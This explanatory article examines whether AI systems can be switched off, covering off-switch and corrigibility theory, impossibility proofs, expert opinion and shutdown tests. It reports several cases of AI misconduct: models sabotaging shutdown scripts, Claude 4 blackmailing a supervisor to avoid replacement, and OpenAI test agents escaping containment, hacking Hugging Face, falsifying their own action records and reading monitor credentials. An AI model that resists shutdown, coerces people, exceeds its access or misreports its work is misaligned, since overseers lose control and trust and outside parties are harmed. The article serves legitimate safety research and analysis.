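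Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers to think these fears overblown, has long maintained that the urge to survive and dominate comes from human evolution, and that machines will lack it unless engineers build it in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with him as an example of this view. The coffee robot is a good reply to his claim about survival, since nobody programmed it to value its life, but a weaker reply to his claim about domination, because a robot could protect its off switch without wanting power over anyone.

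The objection that AI systems may not pursue goals in the required sense at all is harder to answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as "choose whatever maximises expected benefit." Thornley answers that a system need only act as if it wants something, as a chess program acts as if it wants checkmate. That seems fair for AI agents, which companies train to finish tasks. But pursuing a goal competently doesn't mean pursuing it against instructions. Many employees work hard on a task all day and drop it when their manager tells them to go home.

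Much depends, then, on what else the system cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on might help with one of them and damage another. If an agent values both booking a flight and obeying its user, ignoring an order to stop would help it book the flight but would mean disobeying the user. Nobody can tell which goal would win without knowing how strongly the agent holds each, and that can't be inferred from instrumental convergence.

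### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, looked for a design in which accepting shutdown would serve the machine's own goal. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that has the value U to a human. U is positive if the action would benefit the human and negative if it would harm them. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know what U is. It can do one of three things:

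- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and defer to the human, who either allows it (yielding U) or switches the robot off (yielding 0)

A human who never errs will allow the action when U is above zero and stop it when U is below zero, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. The robot doesn't know U in advance, so the value of deferring is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the probability-weighted average. The value of acting at once is E[U], which includes the harmful cases the human would have blocked. Deferring is never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than either if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

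Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human switches the robot off when U is −10, which gives 0 instead.

People make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the robot gains 10 only when the action is good and the human allows it, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It loses 10 when the action is bad and the human allows it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Deferring is then worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, which is less than before but still twice the value of acting.

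The result reverses if the robot is certain that U is +10. The human can't tell it anything useful and will wrongly stop a good action one time in five. Deferring is therefore worth 8, compared with 10 for acting, so the robot bypasses the human.

| What the robot believes | How often the human errs | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | Never | 2 | 0 | **6** |
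| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −10 | 20% of the time | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| Certain of +10 | 20% of the time | **10** | 0 | 8 |

With these payoffs, the robot bypasses the human once its confidence in the action exceeds the human's reliability. If the human is right 80% of the time, the off switch works only while the robot is less than 80% sure that it should go ahead. A robot that is wrongly certain will make the same calculation and do harm.

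Designers would sometimes want a machine to override a person who tries to shut it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But a car that can overrule a toddler must judge whose commands to ignore, and it might wrongly ignore an adult.

The obvious remedy is to make the robot less sure of what people want, but a robot that is too unsure can't pick out actions worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this loss gets steeper as the robot has more options, so the trade-off may be worst for the most versatile machines. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn from other sources might disable the switch and investigate by itself before deciding.

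Neth shows that even a small doubt about the human can lead an AI to act without asking. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer reflects what she really wants. If Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it won't, Rob books without asking.

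The margin is only half a point because Rob is already 90% sure, and Alice would lose little if it were wrong about the hotel. Neth then imagines a machine that is just as confident about a plan, borrowed from Russell, that would halt climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. People would badly want this machine to ask first. Neth accepts that it might defer nearly all the time, but thinks this isn't enough if a single exception could be irreversible.

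The game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. Neth objects that they must instead give the robot sensible starting beliefs about those preferences, which could be just as hard.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also makes explicit that, in the model, the human knows the action's value and only the robot does not. In a real shutdown, an employee looking at an alert about an AI agent may not know whether the agent is doing something harmful, in which case it would be deferring to someone who is guessing.

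### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Deferring to a human before acting is only part of what engineers would want from a safe system. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used that word for the property of an AI system that accepts correction and shutdown without working against them. In their definition, a corrigible system does four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
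- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

The requirement about new systems matters because an agent that obeys its own off switch could still have started a second agent that has none.

Soares and colleagues tried to get the first of these properties by rewarding an agent for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent expects to earn 100 points if it carries on with its normal work but only 20 if it shuts down, and thinks there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. On average, it would earn 60 points. If it could tell a lie that made it lose 10 points' worth of work but ensured that nobody pressed the button, it would earn 90, so it should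 lie.

Raising the reward to 500 points creates the opposite problem, because the agent now has an incentive to get the button pressed. If it can't press the button itself, it can do something alarming enough to make the programmers press it, so a device meant for safety would give it a reason to cause harm.

Setting the reward at exactly 100 removes both incentives, since the agent does equally well either way. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has little reason to report that the button is broken. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

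They also rejected adding a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" had missed. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by fitting it with a refrigerating element. They preferred an agent that never had an incentive to mislead.

Later mathematical work has made the problem look harder. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, across a class of problems in which the agent can also tamper with its own rewards. The proof applies to agents that try to maximize the total of a single stream of reward. It does not rule out designs that keep safety and usefulness as separate objectives.

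Thornley's theorems cover a wider range of agents. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes the problem hard, because an agent that did nothing would meet the first two.

Thornley proves that, under some conditions that seem innocuous, an agent that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. An agent needs patience to work on long projects, but the more patient it is, the more it will give up to avoid being shut down. One that plans a year ahead, for example, may accept losses in January to avoid a shutdown in November.

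The theorems are also meant to help engineers find a solution. An agent can avoid these results only by violating at least one of their conditions, so researchers can examine the conditions one at a time. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that engineers could clearly violate in a way that improves safety and keeps the agent useful.

Thornley later proposed making agents indifferent to how long they run. Such an agent might prefer three coins to one at the end of a five-minute run, but would have no preference between a five-minute run and a two-minute one, so it would gain nothing by postponing its shutdown. Researchers have trained simple agents in small grid games to behave almost exactly like this.

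Thorstad thinks that training an agent to be indifferent to how long it runs makes it give up too much. In one grid game, the agent has two moves unless it presses a button that gives it three more. An ordinary agent presses the button because it can then collect both coins on the board. An agent trained to be indifferent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would do the same even if the long game offered a thousand coins.

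A delivery robot with this indifference might not recharge its battery. Its owner could add a rule about batteries, but would have to think of every similar case in advance. How much this matters depends on how often a useful agent needs to decide for itself to keep going, which can't be determined from grid games.

### Is the danger overstated?

More broadly, Thorstad argues that these arguments don't establish what people use them to establish. When somebody says that a misbehaving AI could simply be turned off, the usual reply is that it would resist. To support a fear of human extinction, that reply has to hold even when the AI's actions are about to cause a catastrophe and people are urgently telling it to stop. Many goals would give an agent strong reasons to stop at that point. For example, an AI that wants to sell coffee would lose its customers if humans went extinct.

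Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad uses a dog to illustrate the gap this leaves. On a walk, the dog picks up something disgusting because it would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. It prefers eating the thing in general, but not after its owner has objected.

A shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong, which should make an agent less sure that carrying on is a good idea. It also gives the agent a new reason to comply, if the agent cares at all about people's wishes. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but considers it a big step from there to an agent that would wipe people out after they had begged it to stop. A dog is sometimes disobedient too, Thorstad remarks, but it isn't going to eat its owner.

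The dog example is a good answer to the claim that Thornley's theorems alone prove resistance, but it is less reassuring about AI in general. Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, and their owners know roughly what they care about. Thornley points out that even the engineers who train today's AI systems have little idea what goes on inside them. Evidence from a shutdown request also persuades an agent only if it trusts the person making the request, so Neth's 1.2% figure is relevant here.

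Thorstad also challenges Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's 2023 argument about unfamiliar situations. They assume that an AI is equally likely to have learned any set of values that would have produced the right behaviour in training. On that assumption, training gives no evidence about how the AI will value new situations. For every set of values that favours shutting down in a new situation, there is another, identical except for two swapped numbers, that favours staying on. If there are many ways of staying on and one way of shutting down, most of the possible sets of values favour staying on.

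Thorstad replies that someone who has never seen an albino snake still knows not to steal one left unattended, because they have learned about theft in general. AI systems also learn general concepts, so one that refuses to help steal a garden snake will probably refuse to help steal an albino snake. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to obey shutdown requests in ordinary cases may also obey them in unusual ones.

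This is a convincing criticism of the assumption that all those values are equally likely. It does not settle how far a model's good habits extend to an emergency, which needs evidence from real systems. Experiments have found shutdown resistance in some current models, but Thorstad notes that nothing serious was at stake in the most thorough of these studies. Thorstad also agrees that more practice with shutdown requests during training would make models safer.

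Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical for more practical reasons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They would rely on methods engineers already use for other risky systems, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it and adding automatic cut-offs. An agent without permission to rent servers or change its own monitoring would have few ways to resist shutdown, however much it might gain.

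An advantage of Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is that it doesn't require anyone to know what an AI wants. But it does require companies to keep permissions tight when looser ones would make a product more useful. The problem is companies' willingness to do this more than an AI's resistance, and the methods can't solve it unless people insist on using them.

Much of this dispute is about human extinction, but many people who doubt that AI could be shut down are thinking of smaller harms. An agent could resist being stopped while stealing medical records or crashing a bank's computers. Thorstad's argument that a global catastrophe would hinder most goals offers little reassurance about these harms, because an agent could steal the records and still have a world in which to pursue its goals.

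### The claim that containment is impossible

Other doubters rely on mathematics rather than on predictions about an AI's motives. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no program could always recognise whether a superintelligence is about to harm people. Their proof builds on the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever.

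The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that someone had a perfect harm checker, which could read any program and say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. The harm checker's answer would therefore reveal whether T finishes. It could do this for every possible T, which Turing proved impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

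Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take in information as complex as the state of the world. Nobody could then make the problem easier by considering only simple programs, as engineers do when they verify train-scheduling software.

The proof is correct, but the paper's title overstates the result. Alfonseca and colleagues use "containment" to mean a method that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it run whenever it wouldn't. A person who is worried can pull the power cable without such a method, and if they turn out to be wrong, they have stopped a harmless program. The proof rules out a perfect automatic safeguard, so it bears on whether anyone can know when to use a switch, but it doesn't show that the switch will fail.

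It also does not show that harm is unpredictable in any particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues say that people can predict the behaviour of some programs, and that approximate methods might bring the error rate close to zero, though never to zero. They also note that billions of programs run every day without proof that they won't start a nuclear war, but say it is not obvious whether that practical safety would extend to a superintelligence.

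Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the impossibility proof but draw a more hopeful conclusion. The proof applies to a checker that must handle every AI anyone might build, but engineers can choose to build systems that are certain to stop.

A neural network that answers a single question performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always finishes. The guarantee disappears when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent that uses each result to decide on its next step. Melo and colleagues suggest restoring the guarantee with a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Another option is a penalty that keeps rising with time until no possible reward makes continuing worthwhile. They compare the limit to mortality in living things.

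If a system always finishes running, a checker can in principle test its behaviour, although the test might take far too long to be practical. Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that checks each output before release and replaces any it classifies as harmful. They think the main difficulty is writing down what counts as harmful.

Halting in the mathematical sense is easy to confuse with being shut down. A program halts when it finishes by itself, but people can shut it down from outside, and even a program that would otherwise run forever stops when the electricity goes off. Melo and colleagues' counter is useful because it works without anyone noticing a problem. But an agent with a one-hour limit can do a lot of damage in that hour, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system safe.

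The counter also has to stay attached to the agent. An agent that could rewrite its own program, or start a copy of itself without the counter, could escape the limit. The same problem led Soares and colleagues to require that a corrigible system preserve people's control over any new system it builds.

Real computers have limited memory, so Turing's result doesn't strictly apply to them. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to the class of all finite machines and to systems that modify themselves, and concludes that no method can certify the safety of a highly general AI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. An engineer could still give up one of the three. For example, a checker that refused to approve any system it couldn't analyze would never approve a dangerous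 one, though it would also reject some safe ones.

### What practitioners expect

The theorists worry mainly about resistance. Specialists who talk about carrying out a shutdown spend more time on reach, timing, will and cost.

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a local cut-off technically trivial and a global one almost impossible, told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He said existing security tools could also isolate a system if defenders know where it is running. For the worst cases, he has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system, an idea Hall describes as far more speculative. People would then have a second powerful agent to control, and they could not have a mathematical guarantee that it would always recognise the right target.

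Nicolas Papernot, the Toronto security specialist, says that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it computing power, as long as it has not left its original environment. If someone used AI to spread a computer worm, he told the news agency AFP in a report carried by RTL Today, defenders would have to interrupt the copy on every device at the same time. Any copy they missed could reinfect machines they had already cleaned.

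Hussein Abbass thinks an emergency stop is possible for a centralised system, but he sees the difficulty starting earlier than Papernot does. He describes two further levels of complexity, in which AI programs have permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems. Stopping everything is much harder at those levels. An agent can reach them without escaping, since its owner may have given it access to the company's email, accounts and cloud storage.

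Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, would replace a single off switch with "an ecosystem of actions" for stopping, isolating or safely scaling back a system that has become unstable. Scaling back could cause less disruption than a full shutdown. For example, a hospital might cut off an AI agent's internet access but let it keep booking appointments. Kahana said companies without the right policies "have no prayer," and he thinks none of these actions will work unless companies decide in advance how they will respond.

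Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls the metaphor of a single kill switch "reductive" because so many technologies are connected to one another. This is a stronger criticism of the public debate than of any particular control, since a bank can still revoke one agent's password no matter how connected other technologies are.

Even Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley, who suggested the keep-alive signal for chips, told Hall, "The problem is, there are people involved." Someone has to decide when the situation is serious enough for a shutdown, possibly before all the facts are known.

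These are brief public remarks rather than studies, and none of the specialists gave a probability of failure. Still, the specialists, who come from security, law and engineering, mention strikingly few obstacles that depend on a hostile machine.

Kahana and Baker both want better monitoring, so that people catch incidents before they get out of control. The off-switch game suggests that better monitoring could also make a robot more willing to defer to people, by helping them make fewer mistakes. In the worked example, the robot stops deferring to a human who errs 20% of the time once it is more than 80% confident that its action is right. If better information cut the human's error rate to 5%, the robot would keep deferring until it was 95% confident.

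## What have tests and real incidents shown?

In tests, some AI models have ignored or sabotaged attempts to shut them down, usually partway through a task, but clear instructions stopped most of this behaviour. In the best-documented real incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026. They didn't need to resist a shutdown, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack until it was over.

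Researchers can repeat a staged test hundreds of times and change one instruction at a time, so staged tests are a good way to find out what a model tends to do when someone tries to stop it. But the danger is invented, and the model may detect that. A real incident shows whether people notice trouble and how quickly they act under conditions nobody designed, but researchers can't rerun it to find out what would have changed the outcome.

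### Models that kept doing maths

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched it off. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The fullest version of the experiment, which Thorstad describes, covered thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

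Those runs contained no instruction to accept the shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instructions explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's resistance fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above "literally any other instruction."

Thorstad concludes that the problem lay largely with one model, and that the results for the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a reasonable reading of how models behave once they are told to allow a shutdown. But a 2% failure rate, or one failure in every fifty uses, is poor for an emergency control.

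### Was it only confusion?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to follow their instructions but couldn't tell which one took priority. They built a similar but stricter test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model failed if it did anything other than proceed directly to the shutdown, even if it only looked through the files first. It passed 7% of the time with no instruction about shutdown, and 84% when the researchers told it in advance to allow one.

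The researchers then told the model explicitly that the shutdown mattered more than the maths, and exactly how to comply. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 in which they said it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Thorstad reports that the clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in all three leading models the team tested. The models also complied every time when the order to shut down came after they had finished the maths, although a model that wanted to survive would have had just as much reason to resist then.

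Palisade published follow-up experiments while the DeepMind team was still writing up these results. According to The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'*, Palisade gave the models strongly worded instructions that it called "unambiguous", and Grok 4 and o3 still tried to sabotage the shutdown. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's new wording in its own test and found that it worked less well than the team's own wording. The two groups agreed that small changes in wording had large effects, but Palisade had also shown that an instruction can seem clear to its writer and still fail.

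DeepMind's explanation fits the results better than a survival drive does, but it is only partly reassuring. An operator in an emergency won't have tested the wording a thousand times. Even a perfect record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter for a model that people use millions of times a day. A model that disables its off switch to finish a maths exercise also behaves like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which resists being switched off without valuing its own life.

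### What 2026 models do when told to stop

The newest large test uses ordinary work instead of a puzzle. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, cut each one off partway through, and added a message telling the agent to stop. They then asked a model to continue from there. Their coauthors include Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorems described earlier.

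The researchers tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, trying six messages at ten points in each, for 63,000 trials. Some messages only told the model to stop, while others gave a reason, such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere in the company. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the message came from its real operator.

With the signature check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one standard set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. The table shows the set with the highest rate. It also gives results without the check and results for fake messages, which an agent should ignore. The researchers hid these messages in files the agent had to read, as an attacker might.

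| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped by fake messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

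Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when its operator told it to, but it also stopped for most impostors. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored all but one of the fake stop requests, but without a signature check it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so besides training models to be more obedient, companies have to give them a way to verify who is asking.

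The signature check didn't always help. On the recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the message was genuine. Another AI model sorted the reasons the agents gave. The most common reason on these recordings was that the task came first, while on the tasks in the table it was that the request looked suspicious. Kimi K3 treated one order to stop as a deadline. When the message warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

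Outright refusal was fairly rare. In 77% of the failures without a signature check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time.

These rates are far below the 88% to 95% of 2025, but the two tests differ too much to show how much the models have improved. A written request to stop is also the mildest form of shutdown, because it depends on the model's cooperation. If the model doesn't comply, the operator can still end the program or cut the power. Disobedience matters most when the operator can't do either, for example because the agent is running on machines that someone else controls.

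Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had outside judges assess how obvious their tests were, and those based on real developers' work were much harder to recognise. In these less obvious tests, four of the seven models stopped every time. That is mildly reassuring, though a model could still have noticed something the judges missed.

### Are the models acting out a story?

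Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including plenty of fiction about computers that resist being shut down. A model facing a shutdown might therefore act like the computers in those stories.

Thorstad describes a test, published by Anthropic in June 2025, in which Claude 4 read invented company emails. From these it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) writes that in further simulations, nearly every leading model was willing to attempt blackmail or corporate espionage, or even to let someone die, to avoid being shut down or replaced.

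Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation here, because most models still blackmailed the supervisor when Anthropic's researchers gave them no particular goal. But the secret affair, deadline and single incriminating email resemble the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on many thrillers could easily recognise that plot and continue it.

Some evidence suggests that models notice when a situation seems staged. In a third of the runs it failed in DeepMind's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. That shows it suspected a puzzle, which isn't the same as imitating HAL. In the programming tests, the models mostly wrote about ordinary workplace concerns such as unfinished work and suspicious messages.

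None of these experiments can settle the question, because the researchers didn't control the models' training data. In a better test, researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one with stories about rebellious machines and one without, and compare how they respond to being shut down.

Researchers have to be just as careful about attributing a wish to survive to AI models. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an attempt to make a very small model more likely to accept shutdown by adjusting its internal activity. The paper treats the model's choices to keep running as behaviour, not as evidence of a motive or intention. The motive may not matter much to a person trying to stop an AI, because a model that resorts to blackmail in imitation of a film villain is still blackmailing someone.

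### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off and in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

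OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their work, and to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

According to the technical report OpenAI released in August, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. Software developer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained control of several groups of the company's machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI had received warnings well before then.

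| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did | How the shutdown failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop | Will |
| 4–5 July | An internal service went down, and staff found that it had been compromised | Closed the service and cancelled the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July | Timing |
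| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it didn't know | Timing |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to the breach | Stopped the tests | It worked, but too late |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the models involved | Reported all of them shut down on 23 July, then found one more version on 29 July | Reach, for six days |

OpenAI stopped the tests 23 days after the first alarm in the table and nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access a month before that alarm.

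The people who could have stopped the test on 27 June decided not to because they misjudged what they were looking at, rather than because they lacked the will. They don't seem to have been protecting profits, since stopping a test would have cost OpenAI very little. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board when the company closed the compromised service eight days later.

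### How the attack ended

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, says the company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. But it couldn't switch the agents off, because they were running on someone else's computers and it didn't know whose. The victim of an attack like this starts out with no access to the machines that would have to be shut down.

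OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was safe. It made the connection only on 20 July, when the two companies found they were cancelling the same passwords.

By then the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending it, and an important part of the attack stopped without anyone deciding to stop it. Wijk and colleagues attribute much of the drop in activity on 12 July to the end of many agents' test runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer.

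When OpenAI shut the models down, the difficult part was finding them all. In its description of the response, OpenAI doesn't mention any agent fighting the shutdown. During the attack, some agents had crashed or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. This is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive, but it would do little to reassure an operator, because the rest of the group carried on.

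The agents had other ways to make a shutdown harder. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised the alarm that finally led to the discovery. Less than three hours later, according to OpenAI, agents inside its network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. If agents could use such credentials to interfere with an alarm, a delay of a few hours could become much longer.

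One of the two models involved in the breach was GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always stopped when told to in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. It played a smaller part than the other, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the tests were very different from the breach. Still, a model's willingness to stop when told to offers protection only if someone tells it to stop.

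A safety measure can also get in the way of an emergency response, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked them because the material looked like hacking. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that they said would usually take days. This helped to contain the damage, even though open-weight models are among the hardest to shut down everywhere.

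Readers quickly compared the incident to fiction. One commenter under Hugging Face's announcement called it "Literally the plot of terminator 2," and another corrected this to *Terminator 3*, in which Skynet has no central machine to destroy. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared the company's later 23-page account to a "sci-fi novel." The third film is a fairly good comparison for where the agents were, but OpenAI, unlike the film's soldiers, could still turn its system off.

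### What companies have changed

OpenAI's response to the breach includes the 30-minute rule described earlier, which requires staff to pause an agent unless they can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that its AI monitors examine the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and that severe alerts go to staff at any hour.

The most important change is that when staff are unsure about an alarm, they must show that it is false before continuing the test. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a clear need to stop it. The new rule would not have allowed this, because the alarm was real. A similar rule on 19 July would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

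The rule depends on someone answering the alert, so OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test if staff don't respond within a short time. Another tool will let staff stop every test of a particular kind at once. Axios reports that the eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Automatic shutdown would remove the delay of waking someone up, but every false alarm could halt legitimate work before anyone had checked the alert. If that happened often, staff would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

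OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company judged the monitor against an attack it had already studied in detail, and the next attack may look different. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm the claim because their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or its planned changes.

Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. The attacks were designed for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot. But a 30-minute rule doesn't help with an attack that never triggers an alert.

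Companies do sometimes stop a system in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. None of the five failures occurred, but this was an easy case because only a limited group inside the company was using the model. Pausing a product that hospitals and banks relied on would be a much better test of a company's willingness to stop a system.

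Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had said their models hacked real systems during testing. Axios mentions these cases only briefly and describes no attempt to shut the models down, so they are evidence that testing environments can fail to contain models, but not of how well an emergency stop would work.

### Testing today's systems for tomorrow's problem

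In 2025 Palisade thought that AI models were "not yet capable enough to meaningfully threaten human control", in a passage quoted by The Week, partly because they did poorly at research or problem-solving that took more than a few hours. That limit now looks much less reliable, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept a campaign going for days, partly by passing work and discoveries to one another.

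Even so, the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In every case the researchers saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, which OpenAI now relies on to catch misbehaviour. Neither the staged tests nor the breach shows how well people could stop a far more capable system that also hid its reasoning.

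## How do experts' opinions compare with the public's?

AI experts are divided over whether people could always switch off an AI. In a survey published in 2025, 35% of experts agreed that people could, but none of the safety researchers among them did. Nobody seems to have put the same statement to the public. In polls of both groups, experts are far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but about as worried that regulation will be too weak.

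### Who counts as an expert?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning after graduating or had published a peer-reviewed paper. About 10% (111 people) replied, and most were academics. About 16% of the respondents worked in industry and 9% in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from doing serious harm.

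The largest survey with published figures on loss of control, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined experts more narrowly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. In October 2023, 2,778 of them (15%) replied.

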